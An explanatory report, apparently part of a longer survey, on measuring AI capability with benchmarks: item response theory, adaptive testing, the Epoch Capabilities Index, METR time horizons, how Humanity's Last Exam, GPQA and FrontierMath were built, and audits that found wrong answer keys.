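Guessing raises the most informative success rate. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing succeeds a quarter of the time, and accounting for this moves the most informative rate from 50% to about 68%. Even at that rate, the question provides only about 62% of the information of a question with no options to guess from. A wrong answer key is worse, because stronger models score no better against it, so the question's discrimination is zero or even negative. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the theory to look for faulty questions.

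### Three models and two tests

Suppose models A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 4, and every question has a discrimination of 1. A mixed test has 100 questions, 20 at each of the difficulties −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. A hard test also has 100 questions, all with a difficulty of 4. The formulas give these expected scores and standard errors:

| Model | Ability | Score on mixed test | Standard error of ability | Score on hard test | Standard error of ability |
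|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30.4% | 0.32 | 1.8% | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 40.1% | 0.32 | 4.7% | 0.47 |
| C | 4 | 69.6% | 0.32 | 50.0% | 0.20 |

On the mixed test, B leads A by 9.7 points, or 2.2 standard errors of the difference. On the hard test, B's lead is 2.9 points, or 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Both models fail nearly every question on the hard test, so their scores bunch together near zero, which is called a floor effect. The hard test is much better for C, and the mixed test would need about 260 questions to measure C as precisely.

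A designer who cares only about A and B could set all 100 questions at a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between their abilities. Their expected scores would be 38% and 62%, a gap of 3.6 standard errors. If C and a rival with an ability of 5 came out a year later, they would score 97.1% and 98.9% on this test, less than one standard error apart, because of a ceiling effect. On the mixed test they would score 69.6% and 78.9%, again a gap of 2.2 standard errors.

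Spreading out the difficulty of the questions therefore makes a benchmark less precise at first but more precise later, as models improve. Benchmark makers who expect rapid progress should accept this and make a good share of the questions too hard for today's models. They shouldn't make all of them too hard, because then nobody could measure progress until the models caught up.

Humanity's Last Exam shows that questions can differ widely in difficulty even when their makers selected all of them for being hard. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which studies AI measurement, has a table of later results for 19 systems on 1,792 of the questions. The share of systems that solved a question ranges from 0% to 100%. The best entry, which combines several models, averages 52%, close to the ideal.

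### Tests that adapt to the model

A benchmark with widely spread difficulties contains many questions that are too easy or too hard for a particular model, and testers can save money by skipping them. Maia Polo and colleagues published an early method, tinyBenchmarks, in 2024. It uses item response theory to help estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from selected questions, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). Metabench followed in 2025. Its makers used the records of more than 5,000 models to choose informative questions from six benchmarks. In the versions that Hofmann and colleagues tested, tinyBenchmarks has 100 questions per benchmark and metabench an average of 143. Both give every model the same short test.

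Fluid Benchmarking, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, gives each model a different set of questions. All models start with the same question. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, and repeats this until it has asked the planned number of questions. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one.

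They estimated the question values from 102 models' results on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, and then tested six other models at between 61 and 94 stages of their training. To check validity, they used each result to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill, and counted how many places the prediction was off. To check stability, they measured how much the results fluctuated between training stages relative to the overall improvement. Lower is better in both columns:

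| Method | Questions per benchmark | Average error in rank | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, ordinary score | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Random questions, ordinary score | 500 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

Ten questions chosen by Fluid Benchmarking did nearly as well as 500 random ones. Most of the gain in validity came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, and most of the gain in stability came from adapting the questions to the model being tested. Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in its selection.

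These results come from fairly small models on benchmarks that no longer challenge frontier models, so the savings may differ at the frontier. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) credits ATLAS, a method that also selects questions by information, with cutting the number of questions by up to 90%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same adaptive loop to safety tests, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to graded scores.

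All these savings depend on someone having run the full benchmark on many models first. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that such results may not exist for a new benchmark, and that some safety-critical tasks need complete coverage. Hofmann and colleagues describe a further problem with frontier models. If no earlier model solved a group of questions, the program assigns every question in the group the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches that group, and the program can no longer rank the questions by difficulty. Testers therefore have to keep re-estimating the difficulties with results from new models.

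Adaptive testing also reduces the benefit of paired comparison, because two models no longer answer exactly the same questions. The reduction is smallest for models of similar ability, which receive many of the same questions.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark usually saturates in one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so it can't show a trend over many years. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question. The main assumption, described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that one number can represent each model's capability and another each benchmark's difficulty. A logistic function of the difference between the two gives the model's expected score on the benchmark.

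Two models can be compared on this scale even if they took none of the same benchmarks. Suppose an old model has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, and their other scores then fix the difficulties of the easy and hard benchmarks, so a model that took only the easy one can be compared with a model that took only the hard one. This fails if either the old or the new model scores at the floor or ceiling of the medium benchmark, so the index needs benchmarks whose useful ranges overlap.

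GPT-5 mini, run at medium reasoning effort, has an ECI of 141.96. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition, and 19% on an earlier version of FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.81 and scored 8% on FrontierMath. A logistic curve through the two FrontierMath results reaches 50% at an ECI of about 147, which would be the benchmark's difficulty if these were the only data.

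The curves also differ in steepness. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will probably saturate quickly, while one with a wide, shallow curve can separate models over a longer range. As in the worked example, the curve is steep when the questions are similar and shallow when their difficulty varies.

An average such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index doesn't account for difficulty. When the company replaces an easy benchmark with a hard one, every model's index falls although no model has become worse, so readers can't directly compare scores from different versions. Epoch AI can add a new benchmark to the ECI without this problem, but readers can't interpret ECI values until someone translates them back into benchmark scores. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI has changed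 how it calculates the ECI, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, measures a task's difficulty on a more familiar scale, the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long people take, not to how long the model works.

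The calculation uses the same logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time, t, in place of the estimated difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). METR fits α and β separately for each model.

The version that METR used until the autumn of 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed them. Typically about four people attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Each model attempted each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

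By early 2026 the best models had reached the ceiling of this set. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so this more than twelvefold range covers almost eleven months of progress. Much of the width comes from how little information the tasks gave about the model. It reliably solved most of the short tasks, few tasks were long enough to challenge it, and for those METR had more often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

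Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest version on November 20, 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

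The longer tasks extend the scale to more capable models, but they also make it harder to check. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and estimating how long they would take moves the uncertainty from the model's results to the difficulty of the tasks. The open-ended tasks are also difficult to grade. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. A model's horizon may therefore be much longer on tasks that a program can check than on work that requires judgement.

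*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, tests how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical spread between people, in the same direction on every task, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The test could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope.

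### Can one number describe a model's ability?

One model can be better than another at mathematics but worse at programming, in which case no single ranking is right for both. Lee shows this in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using separate versions of the ECI. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

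Adding dimensions does not automatically help. Hofmann and colleagues tried statistical models with several abilities, and also a single ability for all six benchmarks, and both did worse than a separate ability for each benchmark. The models with several abilities may have done worse partly because they require estimating more values from the same data. The result supports using one number within a fairly uniform field and reporting different fields separately. The programming index is more useful to a buyer who wants a programming model, while the overall index is adequate for following broad progress.

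Even within one field, equal steps on a scale need not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve. *General capability* points out that if hours measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress combined. METR avoids this by plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale, but the choice of scale still affects whether progress appears to be speeding up, though it doesn't change how models rank.

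### Few models, many of them related

Human exams can draw on thousands of test-takers who learned separately. The AIMS Lab table for Humanity's Last Exam covers 19 systems but has only 39% of the possible results, or about seven answers per question. With so few answers, the standard error of a question's solve rate is about 19 percentage points when the rate is near 50%, and an estimate of the question's discrimination is even less certain.

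Larger collections of models contain many that are closely related. A developer may release a model in several sizes, and other people may publish hundreds of modified copies. Related models tend to fail the same questions, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence about difficulty than a thousand independent ones would. A question may look hard only because one popular family of models lacks a fact.

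Researchers can limit the damage by estimating fewer values, for example by giving all questions the same discrimination, or by pulling extreme estimates towards the average. They can also check the result on models not used in the estimation. Hofmann and colleagues did this and also excluded relatives of the test models from the estimation, so their savings don't come only from similarities between related models. The check covers only known kinds of models, and different questions could still be hard for a model trained in a new way.

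### Hard for people and hard for models

The time a task takes humans is a useful measure of difficulty only if models find long tasks harder than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models. They let the relationship between difficulty and human time take any rising shape instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

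Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did. It changed the horizon estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are far behind the current frontier. For newer models, the greater concern is long tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays nearly straight.

Tasks that take people the same time also vary widely in how hard they are for models. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Which tasks fall into which group can't be predicted from human time. The link between human time and model success may be even weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by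 METR on video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found human time a poor predictor of success.

Designers should therefore estimate difficulty from models' own results when choosing questions that separate models. The time humans take to answer a question is better suited to explaining what a score means, and only in fields where someone has checked that this time predicts what models can do. A benchmark maker can use both measures, selecting questions by the first and reporting results by the second.

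## Construction records: how frontier benchmarks get their difficult questions

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from models' answers. Benchmark makers don't have those answers while they are writing the questions, so they need another way to judge difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam tried every draft on current models and kept those the models failed. GPQA and FrontierMath relied on people's judgement, and some newer mathematics benchmarks consist of problems that nobody had solved. Each method biases the finished set in a different way.

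### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam. The preprint that introduced the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), lists the models that screened the drafts: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. A question with a free-form answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

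The numbers at each stage come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature*:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get a question past the models | over 70,000 | – |
| Questions that passed and went to reviewers | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | about 6,000 | 46% |
| Public questions today | 2,500 | 42% |

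The 70,000 attempts probably include many versions of the same question. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by altering the number of answer options.

In the first round, each question received one to three reviews and a score from 0 to 5. Reviewers rejected questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, but they could accept trivia and chess problems that were hard enough. In the second round, organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the final questions. They marked down questions that were hard only because of long calculations, which the models had to do without a calculator.

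The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The $500,000 in prizes works out at $200 per public question.

Because of the five-minute limit, the organisers kept checking questions after the launch in January 2025. They invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The public set shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500.

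### Scores at launch and since

The table shows the scores of the models the organisers tested first, followed by those of some later models. Claude Fable 5's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, where it was the highest in August 2026.

| Model | Used to filter drafts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
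| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% (text only) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | 55.5% (text only) |

Leaving out the questions with images makes little difference. GPT-4o scored 2.3% without them and o1 scored 7.8%.

### How filtering by models distorts the scores

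Adversarial filtering keeps only the questions that chosen models answered wrongly, which guarantees low scores at launch. GPT-4o's 2.7% is a poor measure of how much the model knew, because the organisers had removed nearly every question it could answer. Its score is above zero because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and because some multiple-choice questions passed the filter despite a correct answer. The organisers chose not to delete the questions that models got right the second time. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

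Three of the filter models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, may have done worse than chance. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A program that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8%, which is more than any of the three models scored.

Filtering also puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage against other models. Suppose models A and B can each answer 30 of 100 draft questions, including 20 that both can answer. If the organisers filter with A alone, 70 questions remain. A scores close to zero on these, while B can answer 10 of them and scores about 14%.

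The size of this effect in Humanity's Last Exam is unclear. The four filter models in the table average 4.9%, and the four others tested at launch average 7.9%. But three of those others are newer models trained to reason at length, and they might have scored higher anyway. Grok 2 was not a filter and still scored only 3.0%, so questions that were hard for the filter models were mostly hard for it too.

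The same selection affects how well the benchmark measures calibration. The organisers asked each model how confident it was in each answer and compared that with how often it was right. The typical gap was above 70 percentage points for every model at launch, which they interpret as severe overconfidence. But filtering could make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is 80% confident on each of 100 draft questions, it should get 80 right and 20 wrong. Filtering then keeps only the 20 it got wrong, on which it is still 80% confident and almost never right. Filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5, which was not used to filter the questions, still had a gap of 50 points.

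The most serious problem is that filtering concentrates faulty questions, since nearly all questions with wrong answer keys pass the check. Suppose contributors write 1,000 drafts, 5% have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. All 50 faulty drafts survive, but only 190 of the 950 sound drafts do. The faulty share is then 50 out of 240, or about 21%. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve,

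faulty share after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

Better filter models increase the share of surviving questions that are faulty. If they solve 95% of the sound questions, about 51% of the surviving questions are faulty, even though the contributors made no more mistakes. Ambiguous questions are also likely to survive, because a model may choose a reasonable interpretation that the contributor didn't have in mind.

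Human reviewers can remove some of the faulty drafts. If they caught half of the 50 and kept every sound one, the faulty share would fall to about 12%, but reviewers with five minutes per question may not catch that many. The organisers later estimated from their own audits that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

Adversarial filtering remains attractive because it spared reviewers from reading tens of thousands of drafts that models could already answer. Its drawbacks would be easier to accept if the organisers had also kept a random sample of the rejected drafts. Scores on that sample would show how much of the difficulty came from the subject matter and how much from the selection.

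### GPQA: experts against skilled non-experts

Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023. An expert wrote each question, other experts in the same field answered it, and skilled people from other fields then tried it with access to the web. A good question was one that only the experts could answer, which is why the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. The Diamond subset consists of questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key and most of the non-experts failed.

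This method reduces the share of wrong keys, whereas filtering by models increases it. GPQA questions have four options, so an expert who is right 65% of the time picks any particular wrong option about 12% of the time. If two experts answer independently, both match a correct key 42% of the time and a wrong key 1.4% of the time. If we start again with 1,000 drafts, 50 of which have wrong keys, about 401 questions with correct keys survive and fewer than one with a wrong key. Real experts share some misconceptions, so the true error rate will be higher than this estimate.

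The method is expensive because several qualified people must work on every draft. It also limits how hard the questions can be. In the example, it discards more than half of the sound questions because at least one expert got them wrong, and these will tend to be the hardest. A question that only its author can answer would never pass. This may be one reason models saturated GPQA Diamond before Humanity's Last Exam, though GPQA Diamond is also easier because it is multiple choice.

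### FrontierMath: difficulty tiers set by mathematicians

Epoch AI had mathematicians write new problems for FrontierMath and sort them by difficulty. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the original set as 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and many take a specialist hours or days. Tier 4 problems are research-level and can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The corrected version of June 2026 has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

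Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a matrix, that a program can check. A model submits its answer as Python code and gets one point if it is correct and none otherwise. Problem writers were supposed to choose answers that nobody could guess without doing the mathematics, and other mathematicians reviewed the problems. A problem could be included even if a particular model could solve it, so the design has no built-in penalty for one company's models.

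Some contributors and outside mathematicians have criticised the results. One contributor treated resistance to guessing as essential, while another admitted that he hadn't fully taken the requirement into account. A model is unlikely to guess a large integer blindly, but it might compute the first few cases of a pattern, extrapolate to the case in the question and get full marks without being able to prove anything.

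The critics also found it hard to tell how much mathematical skill a score showed. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath (Epoch AI's own test gave 11%), yet one former Olympiad medallist found that the model struggled with school competition problems that required a proof. Because nearly all the FrontierMath problems were secret, outsiders couldn't examine the ones it had solved to judge how impressive they were.

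Epoch AI's lead mathematician replied that the score was higher because the model had been given far more time to reason than the public could give it. In the transcripts, the model was fairly good at catching its own mistakes. He accepted that secrecy made the results harder to interpret, and said Epoch AI planned to publish the problem authors' comments on the model's reasoning and hold a competition to see how people would do. The extra reasoning time explains the gap between the two scores, but it doesn't answer the point about proofs. A FrontierMath score is more useful for ranking models than for deciding what kind of mathematician a model resembles.

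Later results also cast doubt on the tiers. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 has only 43 problems, which gives a standard error of about five points, so it may still be slightly harder for the model. But a problem that takes an expert weeks is no longer much harder for the model than one that takes hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4 and calls it saturated.

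Faulty problems also affected estimates of how much room for progress was left. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined all available runs in autumn 2025 and found that models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that even unlimited repeat runs would not raise this share above 70%. Epoch AI later suspected fatal errors in about a third of the problems, so wrong answer keys alone could have produced roughly that limit.

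### Unsolved problems as questions

Benchmark makers can avoid the question of what a score means by using problems that mathematicians want solved anyway. Epoch AI released the first version of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, and it had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. Mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides whether they are notable enough. A problem in the least notable of the four categories, "Moderately Interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

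An unsolved problem has no answer key, so Epoch AI writes a program for each one, called a verifier, to check proposed solutions. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows. If you multiply any two rows entry by entry and add up the results, the total must be zero. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a grid, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly.

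This requirement limits which mathematics the benchmark can include. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which no simple program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges a bias towards problems that require a concrete object or algorithm, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and adds that AI may be especially good at these. Some of the objects may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept.

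Verifiers can also be faulty. According to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page for the open problems, Epoch AI dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might not have recognised a correct solution. It dropped another in September because it was no longer confident that a solution small enough to check existed.

### Checking proofs with Lean

A second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, covers more of mathematics by asking for proofs. It has 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A false conjecture is still a usable question because the model can disprove it.

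Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and calls the choice personal and subjective. Some of the problems are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new idea might solve several of them. Three others are versions of one question, whether the chromatic number of the plane is 5, 6 or 7, so a proof of one would settle all three.

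Lean makes wrong marks very unlikely, provided that the problem is stated correctly. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had generated with AI, and existing software compares each submission with the official statement to stop a model from proving something easier. However, scores could considerably understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on results that are not yet in Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

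In the first test, each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. This alone doesn't show that Astra is better, because even if two models were equally good, the same one would solve both problems half of the time. Further attempts provide stronger evidence about these two problems, because Astra solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more problems at least once, but the extra attempts raised the total cost from about $20,000 for the official run to over $220,000.

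Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that uses expert referees rather than computers to check proofs. Contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, which guarantees that each problem has a solution. Thirty referees graded 39 proofs by four AI systems, and for seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. Human grading allows any kind of mathematics, but experts must grade every new system's proofs.

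### What happens when a problem is solved

An open problem loses much of its value once someone publishes a solution, because later models may have read it and finding it again would not advance mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by October 29, 2026, less than two months after it was announced. Many of the solutions came from a single release of results from an internal OpenAI model, described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

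Solutions to the Open Problems set are harder to count. Epoch AI retires each problem after the first solution, so it doesn't publish percentage scores for the set. Its change log lists the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI in August, but the listing is provisional because the team consisted of three people and Claude. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for several problems that people had solved by directing AI closely.

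The count also depends on judgements made later. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a problem by the mathematician Will Brian, who expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Epoch AI removed the problem in July, judging in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That may have been right, but a problem can look less important once it has been solved. If benchmark makers reconsider only the solved problems, they will make AI's record look weaker than it was.

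Retiring solved problems has much the same effect as adversarial filtering. The remaining problems are the ones earlier models could not solve, so new models' scores start near zero again. The share of impossible problems also grows. If 12 of 50 problems have no solution and AI solves 20 of the other 38, the impossible share rises from 24% to 40% (12 of the remaining 30). For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI plans to compare future models only on problems that were still open when those models' training data ended. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves fewer problems and more chance error.

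### Limits of the makers' own accounts

Construction records are good evidence of how a benchmark's makers chose their questions, and readers can use them to predict the direction of a bias. For example, anyone who knows which models were used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam can tell which scores are probably too low. Readers can't determine the size of the bias from these records, because the makers didn't build an unfiltered version for comparison.

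The records are weaker evidence that a score measures what people think it measures. Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not the ability to do research independently. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly write that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, but not whether it can find good ones.

A careful procedure also doesn't guarantee correct answers. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, although mathematicians wrote and reviewed them and the description of that process gave no reason to expect so many.

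## Audits: wrong answer keys and flawed tests

Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, but only when it checked the finished set. Other auditors have found faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and MMLU. The error rates they report range from a few percent to more than half, partly because they checked different kinds of questions and defined errors differently.

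### How wrong keys lower scores

Suppose a model would get a share a of a benchmark's items right if graders marked every item correctly. Suppose also that a share e of the items are faulty, so that a correct answer gets no credit. If the faulty items are as hard as the others, the model's expected score is

score = a(1 − e)

If 15% of the items are faulty and no model gets credit for them, a perfect model scores 85%, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 59.5%. The gap between the two imperfect models shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but their order stays the same. In a paired comparison, the faulty items don't help distinguish the models, so 1,000 items with 15% faulty separate models about as well as 850 sound ones.

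Wrong keys matter more as models improve. The share of a model's failures that come from faulty items is

e / (1 − a(1 − e))

If 6% of a benchmark's items are faulty and a model fails all of them, they account for 14% of its failures when it gets 60% of the sound items right, and 56% when it gets 95% right. Faulty items already account for many failures in image recognition, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on image benchmarks and found that 31% to 37% of the five best models' errors were on images with wrong labels.

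The formula assumes that models never get credit on a faulty item. But a model may make the same mistake as whoever wrote the key, or have memorized the published answer. If it gets credit on a share g of the faulty items, its score is higher by ge than the formula predicts.

### The FrontierMath audit

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used a cautious 10%, although the institute then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

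Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records more errors, found in January 2026, in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers, and GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 gained a point. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of a public problem. The grader had marked several models wrong even though they had correctly solved the problem as printed.

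Epoch AI believed that most of the flags from its AI-assisted review in May were right, but it waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. It released the corrected version on June 12:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

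Epoch AI called the errors small but critical. It could repair nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1–3, but it had to remove more than a third of those in Tier 4.

The early estimate was probably so low because reviewers easily overlook mistakes when reading someone else's solution. A strong model that solves the problem from scratch gets a different answer, so the reviewer knows where to look. Few models could do that for FrontierMath problems in 2024.

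The audit left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, the same share that models had together solved by October 2025. This suggests that models had already solved most of the problems that were solvable as written, though the match may be partly a coincidence. Epoch AI had concluded at the time that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard for models.

### Did corrections double GPT-5.5's score?

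Epoch AI reported that every model's score rose after the corrections and that the rankings stayed similar, but its announcement gives no figures for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, GPT-5.5's score rose from about 35% on the original Tier 4 to about 72.5% on the corrected one. The Decoder reported a 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 88% on the corrected set. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 75%, close to the blog's figure, but only the blog gives the 35% score on the original set.

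The formula gives a smaller jump than the one observed. With 19 of 50 problems faulty, a model with a true accuracy of 72.5% should have scored about 45% (0.725 × 0.62). The standard error on the 48 private problems is about 7 points, so the observed 35% is not far outside the expected range.

Both scores come largely from the same problems, so comparing the number solved gives a closer check. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems, and 72.5% is about 30 of the 41 that remained private. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 13 more problems after the corrections, although Epoch AI had corrected only 12. If it solved nine of those 12, about the same share as overall, it must also have solved four more of the unchanged problems than before.

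Luck can explain those four. Under Miller's assumption that a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs on the 29 unchanged problems typically differ by about three. A change in the test setup is a less likely cause, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the same instructions and the same limit of a million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) as the page for the old version. The model could still have been run with different settings for the two scores. Corrected errors probably account for most of the rise, and chance for the rest.

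### Humanity's Last Exam

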